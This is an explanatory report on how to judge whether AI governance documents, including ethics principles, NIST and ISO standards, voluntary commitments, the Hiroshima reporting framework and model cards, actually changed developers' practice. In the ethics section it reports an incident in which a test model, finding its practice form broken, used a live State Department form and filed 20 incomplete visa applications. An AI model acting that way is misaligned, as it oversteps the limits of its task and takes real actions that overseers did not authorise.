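# Which AI governance documents changed what developers did

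## How to tell whether a document changed a developer's practice

Governments, standards bodies, university researchers and AI companies have written AI governance documents, which set out how organisations should build, test and release artificial intelligence. These documents are mostly written for developers, the organisations that train AI models, rather than the far larger number that only use them. Since 2023, a growing share has focused on frontier developers, which make the most capable general-purpose models. Laws set their own thresholds for who counts as a frontier developer, usually based on the computing power used to train a model and sometimes also on the company's revenue.

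Developers now do much of what these documents recommend. They publish test results alongside new models, and a dozen or so have written policies on severe risks. It is harder to tell whether the documents caused these changes, because companies also answer to customers, competitors, lawmakers and their own staff. Here, uptake means a change by developers that matches a document's recommendation. Attribution means showing that the document caused the change and that the change would not have happened anyway.

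### Who writes the documents, and what ignoring them costs

| Kind of document | Usual authors | Example | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Governments, international bodies, professional groups, companies | Statements that AI should be fair, transparent and accountable | Criticism |
| Standards | Standards bodies, government agencies | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST | Lost business, if a customer insists on the standard |
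| Templates | Researchers | The model card, a short structured document describing a model's uses, limits and test results | Complaints from researchers and users |
| Voluntary commitments | Governments, in negotiation with companies | Company promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 | Embarrassment |
| Company policies | The developer itself | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Embarrassment, unless a law makes the policy enforceable |
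| Codes of practice | Experts working for a public authority, with comments from industry and others | The EU code for general-purpose AI | The work of proving compliance with the underlying law some other way |
| Laws | Legislatures | The EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Fines |

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. A signatory is a company that has formally agreed to a commitment or a code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such promises carry no penalty for non-compliance and are often not monitored. Research groups add some pressure by scoring companies publicly, but a low score harms only a company's reputation.

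The rows overlap more than they seem to. Several frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A framework starts as a company policy that the company can rewrite at will. SB 53 changes that for the largest developers in California. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

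### Signing, publishing and doing

A developer can take up a document's recommendation at three levels. Endorsement means that it signs the document or declares its support. Publication means that it publishes a policy or report that matches the recommendation. Practice means that it changes its work, for example by running a new test, adding a safeguard, or delaying or withholding a model. Signing takes little effort, writing a policy takes staff time, and delaying a release can be expensive, so evidence of practice is worth more than evidence of the other two, though it is much scarcer.

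Some companies stop at the lower levels. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but when Stelling and colleagues surveyed the results, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. xAI stopped one level higher. It published a framework that promised to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released its model Grok 4 without a model card. xAI therefore broke its promise to disclose, but the missing card doesn't show whether it ran the tests, and not running them would be a more important failure.

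In 2025, several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models as a precaution because they could not rule out that the models had crossed the developers' capability thresholds, according to an international scientific review of AI safety (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These release decisions matched the developers' written policies, but the same worried staff may have produced both, so the match does not show that the policies caused the decisions.

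A company can also skip levels by changing its practice, for example by hiring outside testers, without endorsing or publishing anything. A count of signatures will not show this change.

### Four features of a recommendation

Four features of a recommendation's wording affect how easily anyone can see whether a developer followed it. Specificity means naming the action and the models it applies to. A named owner is the person, post or body that the document makes responsible. A deadline is a date, or an event such as a release, by which the action must be complete. A measurable criterion is a test that outsiders can use to decide whether the developer has met the recommendation.

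The 2023 White House commitments make a good specimen. They cover red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Companies promised to develop "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for major releases, drawing on independent experts. The text is not empty, since it lists risks that deserve attention, from weapons to bias. But it gives no amount of testing, puts nobody in charge and sets no date for finishing. Almost any company could say it had complied. An invented rewrite with all four features might run:

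> Before each public release of a model within scope, the company's chief safety officer must have at least ten outside specialists, five in biology and five in computer security, spend a total of 400 hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. By the release date, the officer must publish the number of specialists, the hours they worked, the risks they tested and the share of attempts that succeeded.

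The action and its scope are now specific, the chief safety officer is responsible for it, and the release date is the deadline. The ten specialists and 400 hours are the measurable criterion. A company could meet it without making the model safe, for example by hiring ten poor specialists or releasing the model after every attempt had succeeded. Verification also requires someone outside the company to check its claim, such as an auditor who compares the published 400 hours with the timesheets.

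Real documents fall between these extremes. The EU code's deadlines for incident reports range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state bills, codes and commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS. Company frameworks tend to be looser. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to actions as serious as pausing development, often with no indication of who makes the final decision.

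If a document doesn't specify what counts as meeting a commitment, outsiders can supply a criterion later. Wang and colleagues scored the companies by breaking the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. But the scorers then have to decide what "protecting children" requires, and a company can fairly answer that it never agreed to their definition.

### Tests of attribution

Suppose a developer has changed its practice in the way a document recommended. Five questions help to settle whether the document was the cause:

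- Did the change follow the document?
- Does the developer's new policy or report reuse the document's wording or categories?
- Did companies that never signed change as well?
- Do insiders or internal records credit the document?
- When the document lapsed, did the developer go back to its old ways?

The answers deserve very different weights. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), a guide to policy evaluation methods, describes process tracing, which sorts evidence by how much it can support or weaken a theory. A theory that fails a "hoop test" is probably false, but passing adds little support. Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports a theory, but failing to find one does little to weaken it. A "straw in the wind" makes a theory only slightly more or less likely. Evidence that would turn up whether or not the theory was true is of little use.

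A practice that was already in place before anyone drafted the document cannot be its effect, but a practice that began afterward may have had other causes. Wording that the developer reuses from the document can be strong evidence of influence if it is unusual enough, but common phrases such as "risk assessment" are only weak evidence.

Some arithmetic shows the difference. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the ratio

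P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% chance that a document caused a change (odds of about 0.43). If the document was the cause, the change would come after publication perhaps 95% of the time, since companies sometimes act on drafts. If it was not, the change might still come afterwards half the time. Learning that the change came after publication multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and raises the probability to 45%. Learning that it came before multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and lowers the probability to 4%. Suppose instead that the evaluator checks whether an unusual risk category in the document also appears in the developer's policy, which would happen 60% of the time if the document was the cause and 2% of the time otherwise. Finding the category in both raises the probability from 30% to 93%, while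 not finding it lowers the probability only to 15%. These inputs are invented, and people will differ on them in practice, but each kind of evidence does shift the odds much further in one direction than the other.

Developers that did not sign a document are a useful but imperfect comparison group, because they can copy its practices without signing. Records made at the time, such as minutes or release schedules, are better evidence than later statements by executives, who may want to be seen keeping a promise or to present a forced change as their own idea. If a developer drops a practice once the document no longer applies, that is strong evidence that the document had an effect. If the practice continues, the document may have had no effect, or it may have started a habit that outlasted it.

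Even good answers do not prove that a document changed a developer's practice. The UK government guide warns that such methods cannot precisely estimate the size of an effect, and that evidence for one cause does not necessarily rule out another.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the document wrote down what developers were already doing. Drafters often consult companies, and recommendations that match existing practice meet the least resistance. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI in the United States made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. High compliance with such a law on its first day is weak evidence that it influenced developers. The law may still matter later if it stops a company from abandoning the practice when it is short of money.

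Selection is a subtler problem, which other fields have studied for longer. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether treaties constrain the states that sign them or screen for states that would have complied anyway. Von Stein studied a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty and concluded that signing did little by itself to constrain states, once the analysis accounted for the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, disputed both the theory and the statistics. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so proof of screening does not rule out an effect. That logic seems right, but the size of the effect still has to be measured case by case.

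Comparing companies that adopted a document with those that didn't can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster, with a code on reducing pollution but no outside certification until 2002. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000 the toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity of members' plants fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for the rest, but after correcting for the kind of firm that joined, the researchers found no reduction relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. They also point out that a programme looks better than it is if it attracts firms that would have cleaned up anyway, and worse if firms join because they are struggling. With only sixteen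 AI companies, nobody can make that correction with much confidence, but the same bias may be present. The earliest signatories of the White House commitments scored highest, and Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is that their business practices already fitted the text better.

Market demand alone can explain why developers adopt some of the practices in a document. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, as they had promised, but companies selling a product would do that anyway. Reporting a model's weaknesses, or running tests that delay a launch, is better evidence of a document's influence because companies have less commercial reason to do these things, or a commercial reason not to.

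The influence of expected regulation is harder to separate from that of the document. A developer may adopt a practice because it thinks a law is coming, either to be ready or to persuade legislators that no law is needed. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. If a company acted because it expected a law, that expectation deserves at least part of the credit, and the company would probably backslide once a law looked less likely, even with the document still in place.

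Finally, several documents often contain the same recommendation. CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI, among them state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The think tank attributes this to many of the same experts, campaigners and companies working on one text after another. So a phrase that appears in both a company's policy and the EU code may have come from the code, from an earlier commitment, or from the company itself through the drafting meetings. Sometimes an effect can fairly be attributed only to the documents as a group.

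### When there is no public evidence

Outsiders mostly see what companies choose to publish, and a company that publishes nothing may still have acted. Just one of the eight White House commitments included a promise to report publicly, so a zero in the scoring by Wang and colleagues means only that they found no adequate documentation. Stelling and colleagues similarly note that a developer with strong internal controls and a thin safety framework can score below one with weak controls and a thorough framework.

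A company's silence about a measure is stronger evidence of inaction if the company would probably have mentioned the measure had it existed. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, works only if outsiders know about it, so silence is fairly strong evidence that the company doesn't have one. Silence about a programme to catch employees stealing a model is weaker evidence, because describing the programme in detail could help the thieves. The right entry in such a case is "unknown", since a company shouldn't get credit for work nobody can see. There are many such entries, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed how far companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence.

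### An invented case

A hypothetical standards body issues a "Harbour Code" in March. The code recommends that developers give outside testers a new model at least 30 days before release and publish the results under five risk headings. One heading, attacks on water utilities, appears in no earlier document. Two developers, Alder and Birch, sign the code, but a third, Cedar, does not. By December all three have published results from outside testers, and the standards body says its code has transformed the industry.

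Birch had given outside testers 30 days with each of its models, and published their findings, the year before it signed, so the document didn't change its practice. Alder and Cedar both began doing this in the autumn, so the document may have changed what they did, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Alder's report uses all five of the code's headings, including the one on water utilities. Cedar's report uses three quite different headings, which match a questionnaire that large banks send to their software suppliers, so Cedar's change looks like a response to market demand. This also weakens the case that the code changed Alder's practice, because Alder sells to the same banks and might have hired outside testers to satisfy them.

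Then a lawsuit reveals Alder's release schedule. It shows that Alder moved a launch from 2 October to 24 October, with a note that the testers had not yet had the 30 days the code required. A manager wrote the note at the time, for colleagues and not to impress anyone, so it is much better evidence than the blog post in which Alder's chief executive praised the code.

Two years later the code lapses. Alder keeps hiring outside testers but cuts their time to ten days and drops the heading on water utilities. No bank had asked for the longer testing time or the heading.

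The code accounts for the 30-day window and the water utility tests at Alder while the code was in force, but for nothing at Birch or Cedar. It is unclear whether the code also led Alder to hire outside testers, since the banks' questionnaire would have been reason enough. The finding about the 30 days depends on a lawsuit that made Alder's schedule public. Without the schedule, an outsider would have had only a report with the code's headings on it, and could not have known whether Alder had waited for its testers.

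## Ethics principles and risk-management standards

Ethics principles are the most general AI governance documents and the furthest removed from engineers' decisions. Ministers from the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries adopted the best-known set, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019 and last revised it in 2024. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. They are soft law, meaning norms that no court enforces. Gutierrez and Marchant have surveyed hundreds of soft-law programmes for AI. Governments that adhere to the recommendation make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD also calls on companies to follow the principles, but companies make no commitment to do so.

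The safety principle is typical. It begins "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" and rules out "unreasonable" risks. People should also be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves, "as appropriate". The principle is uncontroversial, but it does not specify who is responsible, set a deadline or include a test that an outsider could apply. Three of the other four principles are limited to what is consistent with the state of the art.

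Such a clause can affect a product only if several people act on it, and any of them may fail to. An executive has to adopt it as company policy. A manager has to work out what "safe" requires of a particular system, an engineer has to build that, and a tester has to check it. If the check fails, someone with enough authority has to hold the release.

An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how much detail the middle steps need. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. A useful instruction would have been to keep test models off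 live government websites, or to stop the test when the practice page failed, but developers could not derive either rule from the words "robust, secure and safe".

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives several reasons why the middle steps are so often missing: insufficient training, too few tools for applying principles, companies that disregard professional ethics, and a field that sees little value in philosophy. Even an engineer who understands every principle may have no say in whether to build a product at all, because that is a business decision, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out.

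The computing profession has long known that ethical principles can be too general to guide practice. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, shared by the profession's two main societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, warns in the preamble to its short version that "without the details, the aspirations can become high sounding but empty". The full version supplies the details as clauses with examples. Later documents tried other remedies, such as the model card, which turns a call for transparency into a form to fill in.

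### Testing a code of ethics on programmers

The ACM also has its own general code, which it describes as a basis for ethical decision making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changed the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional programmers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

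Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full one. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one vignette, based on a dispute between Waymo and Uber, they chose between copying company data onto a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office.

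The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. The researchers tracked the students' use of the web page, and leaving out the two who barely looked at it did not change the result.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. The published counts imply that 43% of the professionals who saw the ethics code would write such software, against 38% of those who did not. The largest gap among professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code and 50% of those who did not chose the same option. That gap would be statistically significant on its own, but with 11 independent comparisons there is a 43% chance that at least one will appear significant by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Students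 showed no such gap there (45% against 47%), which makes luck the more likely explanation.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 27 percentage points, and correcting for multiple tests makes detection harder. The study would probably have missed a code's effect if it changed the decisions of one programmer in ten. The control group had also just heard that its employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the ACM's text to that statement. It cannot show the effect of either compared with no message.

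McNamara and colleagues wrote only that they had found no evidence of an influence. They also cited six earlier studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI guidelines, overstated their finding by reporting it as showing that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero".

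A news story may have influenced the students more than the code did, since a remembered scandal supplies detail that a principle lacks. When the researchers asked afterwards about news the students had recognised, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. About a quarter of the other 44 had. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may differ from those who don't.

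The result applies only partly to AI companies, because it concerns what individuals said they would do at an invented employer, with a code written for all of computing. Decisions about testing or releasing a frontier model usually involve managers, lawyers and several teams. The test conditions favored the code in one respect, since participants had it open in front of them, while an employee may not have looked at the company's principles since the first day at work. But the experiment did not test the training, review boards and discipline that a company can use to enforce its principles.

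Later evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Koetz (2025), studying ethical decisions in companies generally, found that where colleagues behave badly, rules do not work without a punishment policy. Researchers in Oslo analysed a 2024 survey of 421 programmers, and IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet if their work put them in a compromising position, most would ignore it. These programmers could evidently recognise an ethical problem, so more principles would probably not have helped them much.

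Ethics principles can now also reach software through the instructions programmers write for AI coding agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files that configure such agents and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them, mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow these statements. The statements mainly concern the people working on the code, whereas public principles are meant to protect users and society.

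### What NIST and ISO ask for

Risk-management standards set out how a company should organise itself to handle risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, has four parts. "Govern" covers policies, roles and lines of responsibility. Under "Map", the organisation should work out what a system is for and whom it could harm. Under "Measure", it should test for those harms, and under "Manage", it should decide which risks to reduce, which to accept and whether to go ahead with the system. Each part is divided into numbered outcomes. Measure 1.3, for example, calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

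That is much more specific than "safe", but it still leaves the hard choices to the company. The AI policy think tank IAPS (2024) urged NIST to give outside evaluators authority over the methods and scope of their tests, and to set minimum resources for auditors. Without such terms, a company could satisfy Measure 1.3 by having two consultants examine a model for an afternoon.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. NIST has since moved towards narrower guidance. In October 2026, shortly after the White House told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training, as Hoefer reports.

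The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers similar ground in a form that an auditor can check. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its work. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls and justify leaving any out, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. The company also sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

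Certification usually begins with two audits, one to check whether the company's documents are ready and another to check whether staff follow them. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a practitioner's online guide, describes the central document as the company's list of chosen controls, which auditors compare with impact assessments, internal audit reports and a register of models. The auditors return during the certificate's three-year life to review changes and newly added systems. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises a 2025 companion standard that sets requirements for the auditing firms.

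So an auditor might ask to see the procedure for assessing a new model, the completed assessment, and proof that somebody dealt with the problems it listed. The auditor does not have to find out whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen.

### Claimed alignment, certificates and changed practice

Any company can announce that it is aligned with the NIST framework, but this shows only that it endorses the framework. A certificate is better evidence of what a company does, because an outsider has examined its records. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

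Each company chooses the scope of its certificate. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the audit firm BDO, explains that some organisations include all their AI services from the start, while others begin with a core set, and that only some include AI they use internally. Google Cloud and Microsoft list what their certificates cover, with Microsoft publishing separate notices for Azure and Microsoft 365. *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, an article by the compliance firm Bright Defense, repeats the wording of OpenAI's security page.

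| Company | Stated scope |
|---|---|
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models on Azure; Security Copilot; Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models |

Anthropic publishes its certificate through its online Trust Center. The scopes in the table mostly cover things that customers can buy. A certificate for the Gemini app does not by itself cover a model that Google is still training, and some of the most serious risks arise at that stage. Anthropic already held its certificate when its test model filed the visa applications. Finding and reporting such episodes is part of what a management system is for, so this one doesn't show that the system failed, but it does show how little a certificate guarantees about a model's behaviour.

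Showing that ISO/IEC 42001 changed practice would require comparing what a company did before and after certification, and certificates contain no such comparison. A company that already had risk owners and a model register could pass by tidying its paperwork, while one without them would have to create them, which would be a real change, though an organisational one. Researchers found no benefit from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in the years when it had no outside certification. That is a reason to prefer audited standards to unaudited promises, but it doesn't prove that the audits work.

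Customer demand probably explains much of the uptake. CEPA describes the certificate as something valuable to give "nervous corporate customers", and Bright Defense notes that AWS's announcement quoted an executive at Snowflake, a data company that buys AWS services, on the confidence it provided. The standard still deserves some credit, because without it buyers would have had to write their own questionnaires, and suppliers would have answered each one differently. But buyers press suppliers only about the risks that worry them, which are more likely to include data leaks than biological weapons.

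### The Hiroshima code and its reports

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. It lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to build a way of monitoring the code, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to publish answers to a common questionnaire. The first version had 39 questions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first 24 reports.

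The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 in 2026 by 30 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google appears to have done so too. Cohere joined them in 2026, while Amazon reported only in 2025. Meta and xAI are on neither year's list. The total is a poor measure of uptake by developers because many of the other reporters don't train advanced models. The 2026 list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and, for the second year running, a preparatory school in South Korea.

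A simplified second version came out in May 2026, when the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Submissions remain open, so some may just be late.

The existing reports mostly restate old practice. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the first 24 relied heavily on links to outside material, and that the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one concentrated on models, which makes the reports hard to compare. The OECD does not verify the reports. Any changes they describe may instead be due to EU legislation, which the 2025 reporters emphasised as an influence on their governance, according to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey,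 2025).

Preparing a report seems to have changed how companies work internally. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the OECD's blog, describes University of Tokyo researchers' interviews with 11 of the framework's first 19 participants. Many interviewees valued getting departments to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who did what as much as the published result. This is better evidence than most in this field that a document caused a change, because the companies did that work in order to answer the questionnaire. But the evidence comes from volunteers describing their own efforts, and better coordination does not necessarily make a model safer. When the researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo, several participants objected strongly that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward performance over openness. They may be right about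 participation, but the framework also gives companies little reason to improve if nobody scores or verifies their reports.

The 2026 version makes change easier to detect because it combines tick-box answers with free text. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* analysed reports from 31 organisations, 26 of which build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These figures describe reported practice at one moment. If the same organisations answer the same questions in 2027, changes in their answers will be more informative than anything in the first two rounds, although the answers will still be self-reported.

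### A definition that became law

The best argument for principles is that legislators borrow from them, and the clearest example is the OECD's definition of an AI system. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition to describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. It also changed the environments these outputs can influence from "real or virtual" to "physical or virtual".

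The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, including "physical". The European Commission's first draft of the act, from 2021, had defined AI through a list of programming techniques. The EU replaced that definition with one that matched the OECD's a month after the OECD had settled the wording. California's SB 53 contains a shorter version of the same sentence that also ends with "physical or virtual environments". Matches this close make it very unlikely that the drafters arrived at the phrase independently.

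Credit for the phrase is harder to divide because the EU takes part in the OECD's work, so some of the influence may have run from the EU to the OECD. The phrase also determines only which systems a law covers. The law's other articles set out what developers must do, and the fines give them a reason to do it. Legislators copied the definition, the most exact sentence in the document, more faithfully than anything else in it, including the five principles.

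## Model cards and other documentation templates

In October 2018, eight Google staff and a University of Toronto researcher proposed the model card, now the best-known documentation template in AI. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that developers publish one or two pages of documentation, organized under nine headings, with every model they released.

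| Heading | What the developer should give |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and reasons for choosing them |
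| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards mainly because they worried that average results hide failures. A face detector that finds 99% of faces among four-fifths of its users and 79% among the rest still scores 95% overall. The proposal called for results for each group and included two completed cards as examples. One covered a smile detector. When it labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. The other covered a tool for scoring toxic comments. Its first version did badly on text containing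 words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did better.

Mitchell and colleagues specified what a model card should contain and proposed releasing it with the model. But they didn't make anyone in the company responsible for the card or set a test for whether an entry is good enough. Companies may also withhold proprietary details. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and also recommended outside audits.

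*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) had already proposed similar documentation for the data used to train and test models. Its questions follow the dataset lifecycle, covering motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Dataset creators are meant to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change their plans if a question reveals a problem. A model card is written at the end of the work, when changes are harder to make.

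### From a Google paper to a default page

In November 2019 Google published model cards for the face and object detection features of its cloud image service (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Google Cloud credited the paper "Model Cards for Model Reporting" as the inspiration in its announcement. This is direct evidence of influence, though Google was following its own employees' advice.

Google then released free software for making cards, described in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020). Few outsiders seem to have used it. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that found one public project using the toolkit and 23 others with a model card. The search would have missed any private use.

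Model cards spread much further on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site displays each model's README, the text file that traditionally introduces a software project, as its model card, and refers developers to the 2018 paper for what to include (Hugging Face, *Model Cards*). Margaret Mitchell, the paper's lead author, later co-wrote the site's *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022), which came with an updated template. Another platform, Replicate, added a template inspired by model cards to the default README for new models (Replicate, *A new template for model READMEs*).

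Hugging Face makes it very easy to produce a model card. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* points developers to a button that fills the README with headings and placeholders, and some upload software writes a basic card automatically. The card for *trial*, a model uploaded by the user stanpony, gives a licence and a task, but the entries for code, paper and documentation all read "More Information Needed". Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that cards are "not a requirement when publishing models".

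Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* fills one gap in the original proposal by assigning sections to three roles: a developer for the technical entries, a "sociotechnic" such as a lawyer or ethicist for bias and risks, and a project organiser for the rest. One person may hold all three roles, and someone uploading a small personal project presumably does.

Hugging Face labels every README a model card, so a count of its model cards is a count of README files. To see whether the format affected the contents, Bhat and colleagues compared 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models with 30 GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards, and found similar amounts of information in both groups. Only one of the 50 cards discussed ethics or bias, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 on behalf of the models' creators. Cards from companies and from GitHub developers who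 had chosen the format themselves contained more information. The template could be the reason, but developers who choose a documentation format probably already care more about documentation.

### What 32,111 cards contained

The largest early study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered every model on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. It found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models, or 43%, and used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

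| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In model cards, developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

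Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 had text that matched the output of two automated model-building tools, which record carbon emissions and write the entry themselves. Apparently only about 97 of 32,111 developers had written one by hand. Automation produced useful information here because software can measure emissions more easily than it can work out who might misuse a model.

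Even completed limitations sections varied in usefulness. Among the top 100 models, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production use. A disclaimer may protect the developer without telling users when the model is likely to fail.

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial to see whether better cards affected use. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, both for these models and for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

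They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and got different results. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after each batch included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison models too.

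If the increase is real, developers would have a commercial reason to write cards regardless of what the 2018 paper recommended, which would make it harder to credit the paper for the cards they wrote. The trial did not measure whether anyone read the cards, chose a more suitable model or avoided a harmful use.

### Why later counts disagree

By 2025 the share of models with a card had risen to 67%. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.25 million cards among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many of the models were adapted from earlier "parent" models. Nearly all models with a recorded parent or offspring had a card, but an adapted model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Around 30% of the adapted models' cards contained the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", so part of the rise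 came from software that generates cards rather than from developers taking more care.

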